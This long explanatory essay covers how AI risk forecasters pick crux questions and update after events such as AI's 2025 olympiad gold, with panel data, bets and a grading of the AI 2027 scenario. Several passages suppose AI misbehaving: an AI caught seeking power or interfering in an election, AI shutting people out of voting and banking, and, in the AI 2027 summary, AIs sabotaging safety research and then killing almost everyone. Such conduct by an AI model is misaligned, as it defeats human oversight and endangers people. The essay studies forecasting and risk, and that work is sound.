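The table shows each group's median answers about seven possible events, all with deadlines around 2030. Each figure is a separate median, so the two risks in a cell may not average to the group's overall estimate.

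| Event | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to AI alignment | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| An evaluator finds the three dangerous abilities | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
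| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
| Top superforecasters think a technology able to cause human extinction is at least 90% likely by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

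The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. These participants already expected AI to become extremely capable, and thought that a capable AI with the wrong goals would probably be fatal. They didn't know whether anyone would solve alignment in time.

A theoretical solution would not change the median sceptic's view, since the median sceptic had not found the theoretical problem convincing. Many sceptics thought that a long chain of things would have to go wrong to cause extinction, and that killing everybody would be very hard even for a hostile AI. They wanted evidence of the missing steps, such as a technology that could kill everyone, or an AI caught seeking power or interfering in an election.

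Both groups would learn most by 2030 from the opinions of people like themselves. The sceptics' top crux was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and the concerned group's was whether well-known safety researchers would become less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were more likely treating a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of new evidence than deferring to friends and colleagues. For example, a superforecaster who learns in 2030 that her peers now put the risk above 5 percent can infer that something has happened that would probably persuade her too, even if she can't yet say what it is.

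Peer opinion makes a poor signpost for a dispute between two camps, though. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about safety researchers said a change of mind among those researchers would not affect them at all. Of all the questions in the study, this was the one its researchers most expected to drive the groups further apart. Peer opinion also works only if somebody in the group responds to events directly. If every superforecaster waits for the others to update, an event that should worry them all could pass without changing anyone's estimate.

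### What the interviews found

In the conditional trees study, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and related risks, for about an hour each. The interviewer asked for an event that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening by a date such as 2030, and that would most raise the person's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. The two then assumed that the event had happened and looked for another at a later date, repeating this to build a tree of events, each of which changed the probability of the next. The researchers offered $1,000 for a question that turned out to be among the most valuable.

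After the interviews, the researchers themselves wrote 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, which helped the researchers choose a shorter list, and then spent about 20 minutes on each question that remained. They also rated ten of the most popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Among questions with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. The highest score in the study, 6.3 percent of a crystal ball, went to a question about AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050 without an effective response. The highest-scoring question with a 2030 deadline, at 3.6 percent, was about AI systems shutting large numbers of people out of voting, banking,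 travel, housing or the internet. The highest-scoring popular question, whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the alignment of superintelligent AI, scored 0.28 percent.

The comparison favoured the interview questions. People on forecasting sites choose questions that interest them, and nobody had selected the popular ones for their value in predicting extinction. The researchers also selected some of the interview questions because the same eight superforecasters had already rated them highly. With so few raters, one person can change an average, and a single strong opinion accounted for much of the score of the question about shutting people out of voting and banking. All eight had taken part in the adversarial collaboration, and their average estimate of the risk was 0.25%. The study therefore shows that interviews can produce questions that would inform this small group of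 sceptics more than popular questions would, but not that those questions would narrow the dispute.

The experts also rated the questions, though only four to six answered each one. They thought extinction would be almost twice as likely if AI shut people out of public life on that scale. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced the results online, a reader asked why such a warning wouldn't reduce the risk by frightening governments into action. The institute replied that the sample was tiny, and that concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration had expected that effect from a different kind of warning, in which AI killed large numbers of people.

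### Canaries

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes another way to find signposts. Researchers ask experts which abilities an AI system would need before it could acquire others, then map the answers with arrows from each ability to those that depend on it. A canary is a milestone with many arrows leading out of it, because reaching it would open the way to many further advances. For example, if experts agree that an AI needs a reliable long-term memory before it can manage a project, run a series of experiments or carry out a fraud lasting months, then progress on memory is an early warning of all three.

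The canary method starts from claims about how the technology works, whereas value of information starts from what a particular person would believe. This gives canaries an advantage in a polarised debate. Blake and Yael could agree on a map of abilities while disagreeing about the risk, and could check the map against events. If AI learned to manage long projects without a reliable memory, both could see that this part of the map was wrong.

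The two groups in the adversarial collaboration already largely agreed about how capable AI would be by 2100. Most of their remaining disagreement was about how fast the most dangerous abilities would arrive, what goals systems with those abilities would have, and how well society would respond. Canaries could help settle the first question, but a map of abilities would help little with the other two unless it also covered goals and institutions.

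Even drawing up a shared map may be difficult. The forum post on conditional forecasting argues that people often disagree because they think with different basic concepts. One person may treat questions about how governments handle two different crises as a single question about whether institutions are competent, while another thinks each needs its own answer. The post suggests that opponents forecast with each other's trees to see whether they disagree about the probabilities or about which things matter.

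### What has happened since

By late 2026, at least one of the 2030 questions appears to have an answer. The question was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list of 1900, or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists, was proved with AI in November 2026. That appears to meet the condition, although under the rules a panel must confirm that AI supplied the key pieces.

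The sceptics had given this a 20 percent chance, and the concerned group 10 percent. By the participants' own figures, it should hardly affect the dispute. The median concerned participant said that such a solution would put the risk at 20 percent, and the median sceptic said 0.12 percent. They gave those answers in ten minutes in 2023, and might respond differently to a real proof that came three years before the deadline.

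Most of the other questions can resolve early only if the event happens. The question about dangerous abilities stays open until 31 December 2030 unless an evaluator reports all three abilities before then, and most of the agreement expected from it depends on no such report appearing. Each year without a report should lower a concerned participant's estimate slightly, but the largest drop would come only at the end of 2030.

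There is also good reason to doubt that participants will update as they said they would. When the concerned group spent ten minutes on a question about two AI disasters, the second worse than the first, their median estimate of the risk if the disasters happened was 37 percent. When they spent about an hour on it, their median estimate was 17 percent, so the disasters went from raising their estimate of the risk to lowering it. The median concerned participant also said that compulsory testing of AI would make no difference to the risk, yet three members of the group lowered their estimates during the study because governments and the public were paying more attention.

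The researchers do not appear to have published a second round with the same 22 people, though the institute has since run other forecasting panels. McCaslin and colleagues suggested that, once questions begin to resolve in 2030, someone could check whether forecasters update as they expected to. Both studies measured beliefs but did not ask what participants would want governments or companies to do differently. One sceptic thought the gap shouldn't matter for policy, because a 1 percent chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity and a 25 percent chance were both "too damn high".

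Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) is an ongoing version of the test that asks the public to forecast whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100, along with four of the most informative questions from the interviews. Forecasters also estimate the risk under each possible answer to those four questions. When one of the four resolves, anyone can compare the crowd's new estimate of the risk with the one it gave in advance for that answer.

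## How forecasting panels responded when AI beat their forecasts

Most of the questions in those two studies stay open until 2030 or later, but one older question has already closed. In July 2025, AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. Several groups had estimated the odds of this years earlier, and all had put them low. Forecasters therefore had a clear, dated surprise to respond to, although an essay from 2017 had argued that no such surprise would ever be clear enough.

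### The fire alarm argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long warned that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, could be catastrophic. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, he argued that no milestone would signal to the world that it was time to act on AGI. He started from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, while those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10 percent of the time.

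Yudkowsky thinks people in a group stay seated when they see smoke because they fear looking foolish, though they believe it is because they are unsure there is a fire. A fire alarm gets them to leave even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. The alarm therefore triggers action without much changing what people believe about the fire.

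Yudkowsky argued that AI milestones can't do this, because anyone can explain a success by saying the task was easy. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned mostly that a machine could play chess without anything like general intelligence. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo's success at the board game Go was better evidence of general progress, because its methods were less specialised, but he expected others to say that Go had turned out to be easy too.

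An example with invented numbers shows how much that excuse can weaken the evidence. Suppose AI has a 50 percent chance of winning an olympiad gold if it is moving quickly towards general ability and a 10 percent chance if it is moving slowly, which gives a likelihood ratio of 5. Now suppose there is also a 50 percent chance that the contest is easy for machines in some way nobody has noticed, in which case AI would win gold 90 percent of the time at either speed. The two chances become 70 and 50 percent, and the ratio falls to 1.4. Someone who honestly doesn't know how hard the contest is for machines should therefore update only a little, but the same uncertainty gives a respectable reason to anyone who would rather not update at all.

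Yudkowsky also doubted that experts who called AGI distant had worked out what their view implied for the next few years. At a conference, he asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them replied. One said that scores on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, would not rise from 50–60 percent to 80 or 90 percent. A few months later, scores on that test rose unexpectedly but remained below 80 percent.

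A forecast that never gets shorter can be reasonable. A commenter on the essay compared the wait for AGI to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the expected wait is twenty rolls. If AGI depends on a breakthrough that could come at any time, even a good forecaster will look badly surprised when it arrives.

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, replied that fire alarms don't work this way even for fires (Grace 2021). In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by actors stayed where they were even though an alarm was also ringing. Grace thought people more often escape danger because evidence and discussion slowly build up, helped by a few who speak early and accept the embarrassment. *Beyond fire alarms*, a forum version of the same essay, lists climate change, the ozone hole and nuclear weapons among the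 risks that people came to take seriously without any single moment when worrying became acceptable.

If Yudkowsky is right, experts should argue over each milestone and remain about as uncertain as before. If Grace is right, their estimates should move in small steps that can't be traced to any single event.

### Odds on a gold medal

*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records forecasts from a long argument between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI would advance. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress than Yudkowsky did, gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would win gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. Christiano gave AI a 4 percent chance of solving the hardest of the six problems.

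The olympiad was a poor test of their dispute. Christiano wrote that plenty of other questions bore more directly on it, but the two of them could not find one on which they disagreed. He still wrote down how an AI winning gold would change his forecasts. His probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, would rise from 25 percent to about 40 percent. His probability of a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap to overwhelming ability, would rise from 30 percent to perhaps 50 percent.

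The first of these updates takes his odds from 1:3 to 2:3, a likelihood ratio of 2. It also implies that four years without an AI winning a gold medal should have lowered his estimate by only about one point, from 25% to 23.7%, since 0.08 × 40 + 0.92 × 23.7 comes to 25.

Christiano also calculated how much credit the winner should get. Yudkowsky had called gold twice as likely as Christiano had, so an observer who had trusted the two men equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold. Without a gold, the observer would trust Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky (0.92 / 0.84). A reader objected that this was far too much weight to put on a question neither man had spent long on. Christiano agreed and moved the calculation to a footnote.

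The medal came in the last of the four years. Both companies' systems scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold, by solving the first five problems and failing on the sixth, the hardest. Christiano had therefore lost on the medal but been right about the hardest problem, where he had felt surer. In his post, he had addressed this case only loosely, writing that if AI won gold in some years without managing the hardest problems, his update would be "somewhat more limited but in the same direction". He had thus promised to end up somewhere between 25 and 40 percent.

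According to a comment under his post, Christiano confirmed that the public betting market on the question should pay out as a yes. Neither he nor Yudkowsky appears to have published new probabilities because of the medal, and Yudkowsky had never said he would. Another commenter, returning to the thread after the result, admitted losing track of which models of the world the two had been arguing about. Since a disagreement is hard to keep in mind for four years, a sentence or two in 2022 about the theory behind each number would probably have been more useful than the numbers.

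Other forecasters had moved their forecasts up long before AI won IMO gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), a blog post collecting reactions, quotes a series of median forecasts for when this would happen. The median was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, then 2028, and 2026 by July 2024. Almost all of the revision came in the first year, and AI won gold only a year earlier than the last median. This looks much more like Grace's slow build-up than like an alarm.

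Even so, the result surprised people who were betting on it that month. Manifold's play-money market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* stood at 45 percent in July 2025. It had been at around 85 percent earlier, but traders lost confidence as the deadline approached.

### What the medal was evidence of

Reactions to the olympiad result were roughly what Yudkowsky had predicted. Elon Musk called it "borderline trivial for AI". Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's system, called it a milestone that many had thought was years away. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that scores depend heavily on conditions such as extra time, hints, or being allowed to submit only the best of many attempts, and he declined to comment on any result whose methods a company had not disclosed beforehand. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, recalled that when he arrived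 at Cambridge as a student, his own olympiad gold had not made him useful to the researchers there.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) makes the most careful argument for ignoring the medal. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates the difficulty of olympiad problems. The five problems that AI solved were rated from 5 to 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 that May, and AlphaProof, a specialised Google system, had solved one rated 40 the year before. A normal contest would have had a second hard problem, and the models might have missed gold without being any worse at mathematics.

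On this account, the new information was how reliable the systems were. Each had one attempt per problem and wrote five proofs without a logical gap, in a field where no program can check a proof written in ordinary language.

Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* (2025) gave a reason to discount a result before the contest, whereas Tetlock's experts found theirs afterwards. It distinguished exciting results from informative ones. Greg Burnham, who made the forecast, gave AlphaProof a 70 percent chance of gold, nearly all of it from the possibility that the exam would be easy enough for the system to grind through. He wrote that such a win would make headlines without being much of an update.

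The winning systems were general language models, and Burnham acknowledged that he had not expected such models to be good at proofs so soon. OpenAI's model worked without tools under the students' time limits, and its developers described the techniques as general-purpose. Google gave its model some past solutions and general tips. Although the bet was about the medal, the method was probably better evidence of wider progress.

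Some people said they had learned nothing from the result because they had seen it coming. A commenter on *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025) called it "obviously going to happen, not an update for anyone paying attention". Others pointed out that the market had stood at about 40 percent just before the announcement. In the same exchange, a commenter pointed to a bet on gold placed when the price was around 20 percent. The bet made that person's lack of surprise credible, but most people who make such claims have no similar record.

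The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in Willison (2025), took a middle position. Litt found the Olympiad gold immensely impressive, but asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not." Olympiad contestants spend about an hour and a half on a problem, while good research takes months or years, and Litt thought AI might struggle to plan over such periods. Litt allowed that these obstacles could be overcome soon. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* also records that Litt thought it pretty likely that many or all of them would be overcome before the end of Litt's career. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, came sixteen months later, in November 2026.

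Litt's reasoning still looks sound for July 2025, since nothing about five easy-to-medium problems pointed to the Riemann hypothesis. But it illustrates Yudkowsky's point that people living through such a period don't know which signs are important.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 exercise that led to the search for cruxes, also asked about the olympiad. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports how they did on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. Four of these concerned AI progress. One was the olympiad question, and the others were about three tests for language models, MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long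 texts). The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Dividing one column by the other gives the likelihood ratio between the two groups. It is 3.7 for the olympiad, so the medal was stronger evidence for the experts over the superforecasters than it was for Yudkowsky over Christiano. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65, but that would be right only if the outcomes were independent. One general speed-up in language models could have produced most of them, so the true figure is probably much closer to the ratio for a single question.

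Outside AI, both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better record on the four AI questions may therefore partly reflect specialists' usual tendency to expect a lot from their own field.

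Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate, and the small gap between them could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But on average, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules: assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but still didn't beat extending the trend. Many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, which favors simple rules.

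Participants' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with any of their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100, so the tournament's organisers could not use it, as they had hoped, to tell whose long-run fears to trust. A superforecaster who had given olympiad gold a 2 percent chance had good reason to raise her forecasts for the next benchmark, but the scores gave her no particular reason to adopt the worried participants' view of extinction. The study graded old forecasts and reported no new ones, so it doesn't show whether anyone changed their views on benchmarks or extinction.

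### One question asked twice

The best evidence about updating comes from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public roughly monthly since summer 2025. In its first wave, the panel rated how much AI would affect society by 2040, using the journalist Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale". On this ten-level scale, credit cards are a technology of the decade (level 7), electricity is one of the century (level 8), agriculture is one of the millennium (level 9), and the rise of humans is level 10.

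The panel answered the question again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times:

| Group | Expected level, summer 2025 | Expected level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
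| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Of the participants, 74 percent stayed within one point of their first answer, 15 percent rose by more than a point, and 11 percent fell by more than a point. A point is one whole level, roughly the distance from credit cards to electricity, and most of these larger moves cancelled out. It seems unlikely that nine months of AI news pushed so many informed people so far in opposite directions. Some of the movement is probably noise from people who answered a vague question afresh without remembering their first answer.

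Each participant divided probability among the levels, and the change is clearer in the level they rated most likely than in the average. The share of experts who rated "technology of the century" most likely grew from 38 to 53 percent. Superforecasters' most common choice moved from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026.

Superforecasters changed their forecasts nearly twice as much as experts did, and the gap between the groups shrank from 0.36 to 0.17. This is the right pattern if the panel's superforecasters started with the same low expectations as those in the 2022 tournament, since people who are more surprised by events should update more. By the spring of 2026, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on some questions. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, their median date for it was 2047, against 2050 for the experts. They expected an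 AI to reach an eight-hour time horizon at 80 percent success in 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

We can't attribute any particular part of this to the medal. The first wave ran in the summer of 2025, around the time of the olympiad, so some participants may have answered after hearing the result, and much else happened before the second wave. The panel also asks only about beliefs, not about what its members or their employers would do differently.

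### Forecasts that expired early

The panel's short-range forecasts are easier to judge. In the fourth wave, in late 2025, panelists forecast AI scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best model to score 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, matching the forecast for 2030.

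The jump was a little smaller than it looks. The test had only 15 problems at that level, so 33 percent means five problems. A reader pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one, and that together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 added two to that total.

Something similar happened in the spring of 2026. When the eighth wave opened on 20 April, the longest time horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This increase was most of the growth that the experts expected by the end of the year, which was still more than seven months away.

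In September 2025, the institute reported that forecasters in its tournament had underestimated how well AI would do on tests. Its panel's median forecasts two months later were still far too low. Panel members may not have read the report, and many of them had not been in the tournament. But a forecaster who knew only that earlier panels had guessed too low could have improved on the median by raising it somewhat.

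### Named forecasters who moved both ways

Forecasters who follow AI full time behaved differently. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks fifteen published forecasts from 2023 to April 2026. They predict when AI will be able to do most purely mental work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Most come from named individuals, such as Ajeya Cotra, Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and some come from the crowd on Metaculus.

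Between 2023 and early 2025, most of them moved their dates earlier. During 2025, several moved them later, including Amodei, the Metaculus crowd, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, and Kokotajlo and Lifland of *AI 2027*. Only the writer Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier that year. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier.

In the year of the olympiad gold, most of the closest observers who revised their forecasts moved full automation further into the future. This supports the view that the medal was weak evidence about when AI would replace office workers. GPT-5's modest time horizon, published a few weeks later, was more informative to them. Their revisions also make them look less like Tetlock's hedgehogs, because they moved against the direction of their earlier arguments and then moved back when the evidence changed.

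The tracker includes only people who publish exact dates and later revise them, which leaves out most of the famous names in AI and anyone who quietly stopped forecasting. FutureSearch admits that its definition fits some of the forecasters only loosely, and it rounds the dates of their revisions to four points in time. At the end of the post, its writer admits to more or less knowing which way the next update will go, which a consistent forecaster shouldn't be able to predict.

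### Good on benchmarks, wrong about money

A survey run by the newsletter AI Digest asked 421 people, most of them early in careers related to AI, to forecast what would happen in 2025. Half of them expected machines that could beat human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI reviewed the results with the survey's organisers and found that on benchmarks this group did well:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
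|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

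The FrontierMath forecast is remarkable because the best score when the survey began was 2 percent. OpenAI's o3 model reached 24 percent soon afterwards, and some participants may have known about that result when they answered. The participants' forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high.

Participants' biggest error was underestimating revenue. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but the forecast would have been too low even with the correct figure of about $6.4 billion. Many participants assumed revenue would double or triple each year, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew nearly fivefold. Participants also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help someone build biological or similar weapons, and OpenAI did raise it.

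The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI largely agrees in its review, but revenue is an exception. Customers were paying for AI at about twice the rate expected by a group of forecasters who were already among the most bullish.

This survey found no link between near-term accuracy and long-run views either. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher forecasts for FrontierMath than people who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Someone can think human-level machines are far off and still expect benchmark scores to rise quickly. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that such machines are several decades away, partly because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to automation.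 A rising score is about as likely under his view as under one with a shorter timeline, so it is weak evidence for choosing between them.

By the autumn of 2026 the misses were larger. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (October 2026) scored forecasts from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public missed by the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

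Todd was more bullish than most, and the tracker shows that he alone moved to an earlier date during 2025. Even so, he predicted a score of only 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94 percent by September. His forecast was also below the 40.7 percent that models had already reached by the end of 2025, if both figures refer to the same set of problems. Todd believes AI is moving fast, which gives him a reason to find that others underestimated it, but his scoring deserves some trust because he lists his own forecast among the failures.

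### Were the updates too small?

An average rise of 0.20 on a ten-level scale is a larger update than it sounds. Suppose an expert in 2025 considered two scenarios, with AI ending up at an average level of 7.5 in the first and 9 in the second, and gave the second a 24 percent chance. Her expected level would be 0.76 × 7.5 + 0.24 × 9, or 7.86, which is where the panel's experts began. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of the second scenario would raise its probability to 39 percent and her expected level to 8.08. The real experts ended at 8.06, so under these invented scenarios they moved about as far as Christiano had said a gold medal would move him.

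That would have been a generous response to the medal alone, because the problems were unusually easy, no system solved the hardest one, and forecasters had spent four years bringing their dates forward. But the panel also had nine months of other news to consider. Over that period, the leading companies' revenue grew far faster than even bullish forecasters had expected, and that evidence can't be dismissed on the grounds that tests are unlike real life. Around the end of 2025, AI also reached a coding score that the panel's own experts had forecast for 2030.

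The experts could reply that they expected AI to be a technology of the century all along, and that reaching a score early changes the timing of AI's impact more than its size. For a question about 2040, fourteen years away, two years either way might make little difference. This is a fair defence of the 0.20, but not of the short-range forecasts, which were entirely about timing and in which the median expert repeatedly expected slower progress than occurred.

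Because these questions overlap so much, errors in the same direction don't prove that forecasters updated badly. A single unexpected improvement in how companies train models could have raised scores in mathematics, coding and time horizons together, so one piece of bad luck could make a forecaster look wrong on five questions. This excuse was strongest in 2022, before anyone had seen the improvement. It was much weaker by the end of 2025, when the panel gave its coding forecast, and weaker still the following spring.

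It is harder to say whether the panel changed its long-run forecasts enough, because nobody asked its members in 2025 how probable they thought the next year's results were under each level of impact. Christiano did write down something similar for one event, but even his promise was too vague to check.

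## AI 2027: a scenario graded by its own authors

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small group of full-time forecasters, published AI 2027, a single story about the arrival of superhuman AI, with dates and figures attached. A forecasting panel, by contrast, answers separate questions and doesn't have to explain how the answers relate. In 2026 the group twice measured how far actual progress had fallen behind the story. Its members' own forecasts moved later through 2025 and earlier again in 2026, mostly for reasons other than those measurements.

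### The story and its numbers

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how superhuman AI might arrive, with predictive accuracy as its goal. Co-author Eli Lifland summarises the plot in a podcast interview (AXRP, *50*, 2026). A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI that is especially good at speeding up AI research. By early 2026 its software progress is 1.5 times as fast as people alone could manage. In early 2027 its systems do nearly all of its coding, and China steals the leading model. Over the rest of that year the AIs improve themselves until they are much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

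Staff then notice signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research, and a committee of company and government people votes on whether to slow down. In one ending it votes to keep racing, and in 2030 AIs with goals of their own kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company pauses for a few months, switches to a safer design and keeps control. The group thought the first ending more likely, but wrote the second to work out what success would require and because it worried that a single ending would look overconfident.

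Much of this was improbable by design. Lifland gave the specific goals the story assigns its AIs perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance of being right, because any exact guess about them would probably be wrong. He also pointed out that a writer who picks the most likely event each month will write a story that is too calm. If something extraordinary has a 3 percent chance of happening in any month, it has a 62 percent chance of happening at least once in 32 months. A failed detail is therefore weak evidence against the scenario, and a fair test has to use its broad trends.

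Those trends were numerical, and for 2025 they included a score on SWE-bench Verified (a test of software repairs), the leading company's revenue and valuation, the growth of computing power, and how much AI sped up software research. In the scenario, that speed-up reaches 1.9 times by the end of 2026, when the leading company has annualised revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. The time horizon curve came from a forecasting model published alongside the scenario.

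### From a pace to a date

Lifland and Kokotajlo set out their method in four steps:

1. Write a detailed, concrete account of how the future will go.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly following the account or heading somewhere else. If they are following it, estimate how fast they are moving compared with the account.
4. Make the forecast correspondingly faster or slower.

In February 2026 they estimated that progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in AI 2027. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 percent of the pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The scenario starts in April 2025 and reaches the beginning of 2027 after 21 months, which would stretch to about 32. It reaches the end of 2027 after 32 months, which would stretch to about 49.

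Only 2.8 months of that 17-month delay had happened when they calculated it. In eight months at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, events had covered 5.2 months of the story. If progress had then returned to full pace, the story would have ended in March 2028. The other 14 months come from assuming that the next three years would be as slow as the first eight months.

Lifland and Kokotajlo expected them to be slower, because companies can't keep increasing their computing power and research staff at recent rates. Allowing for this moved the start of the final stretch to mid-2028 and its end to mid-2030.

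The third step is vague about when to give up on a scenario. Any progress gives some pace, and dividing the scenario's time to superintelligence by that pace gives a new date, so a pace of 20 percent would only move superintelligence to 2038. Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge that events might go in a different direction, but they don't specify a pace or pattern that would show this had happened.

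### The grades for 2025

| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Far behind |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | Far behind |
| 80 percent time horizon, against the model's typical curve | – | 1.04 times the pace | On pace |
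| 80 percent time horizon, against the curve on the published graph | – | 0.66 times the pace | Behind |
| AI's speed-up of software research | – | Year-end estimate close to the scenario's starting value | Behind |
| Computing power | – | Growth as predicted, except perhaps in the largest training run | Mostly on pace |

The clearest miss was on SWE-bench. The best score was 72 percent when the scenario came out, and the scenario predicted a gain of 13 points, but the score rose only 2.5 points in that time. How much this should matter depends on what a forecaster bases their dates on. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that Lifland, unlike the company Mechanize, treats benchmarks as a useful guide to human-level AI, so slow progress on one is evidence against his dates.

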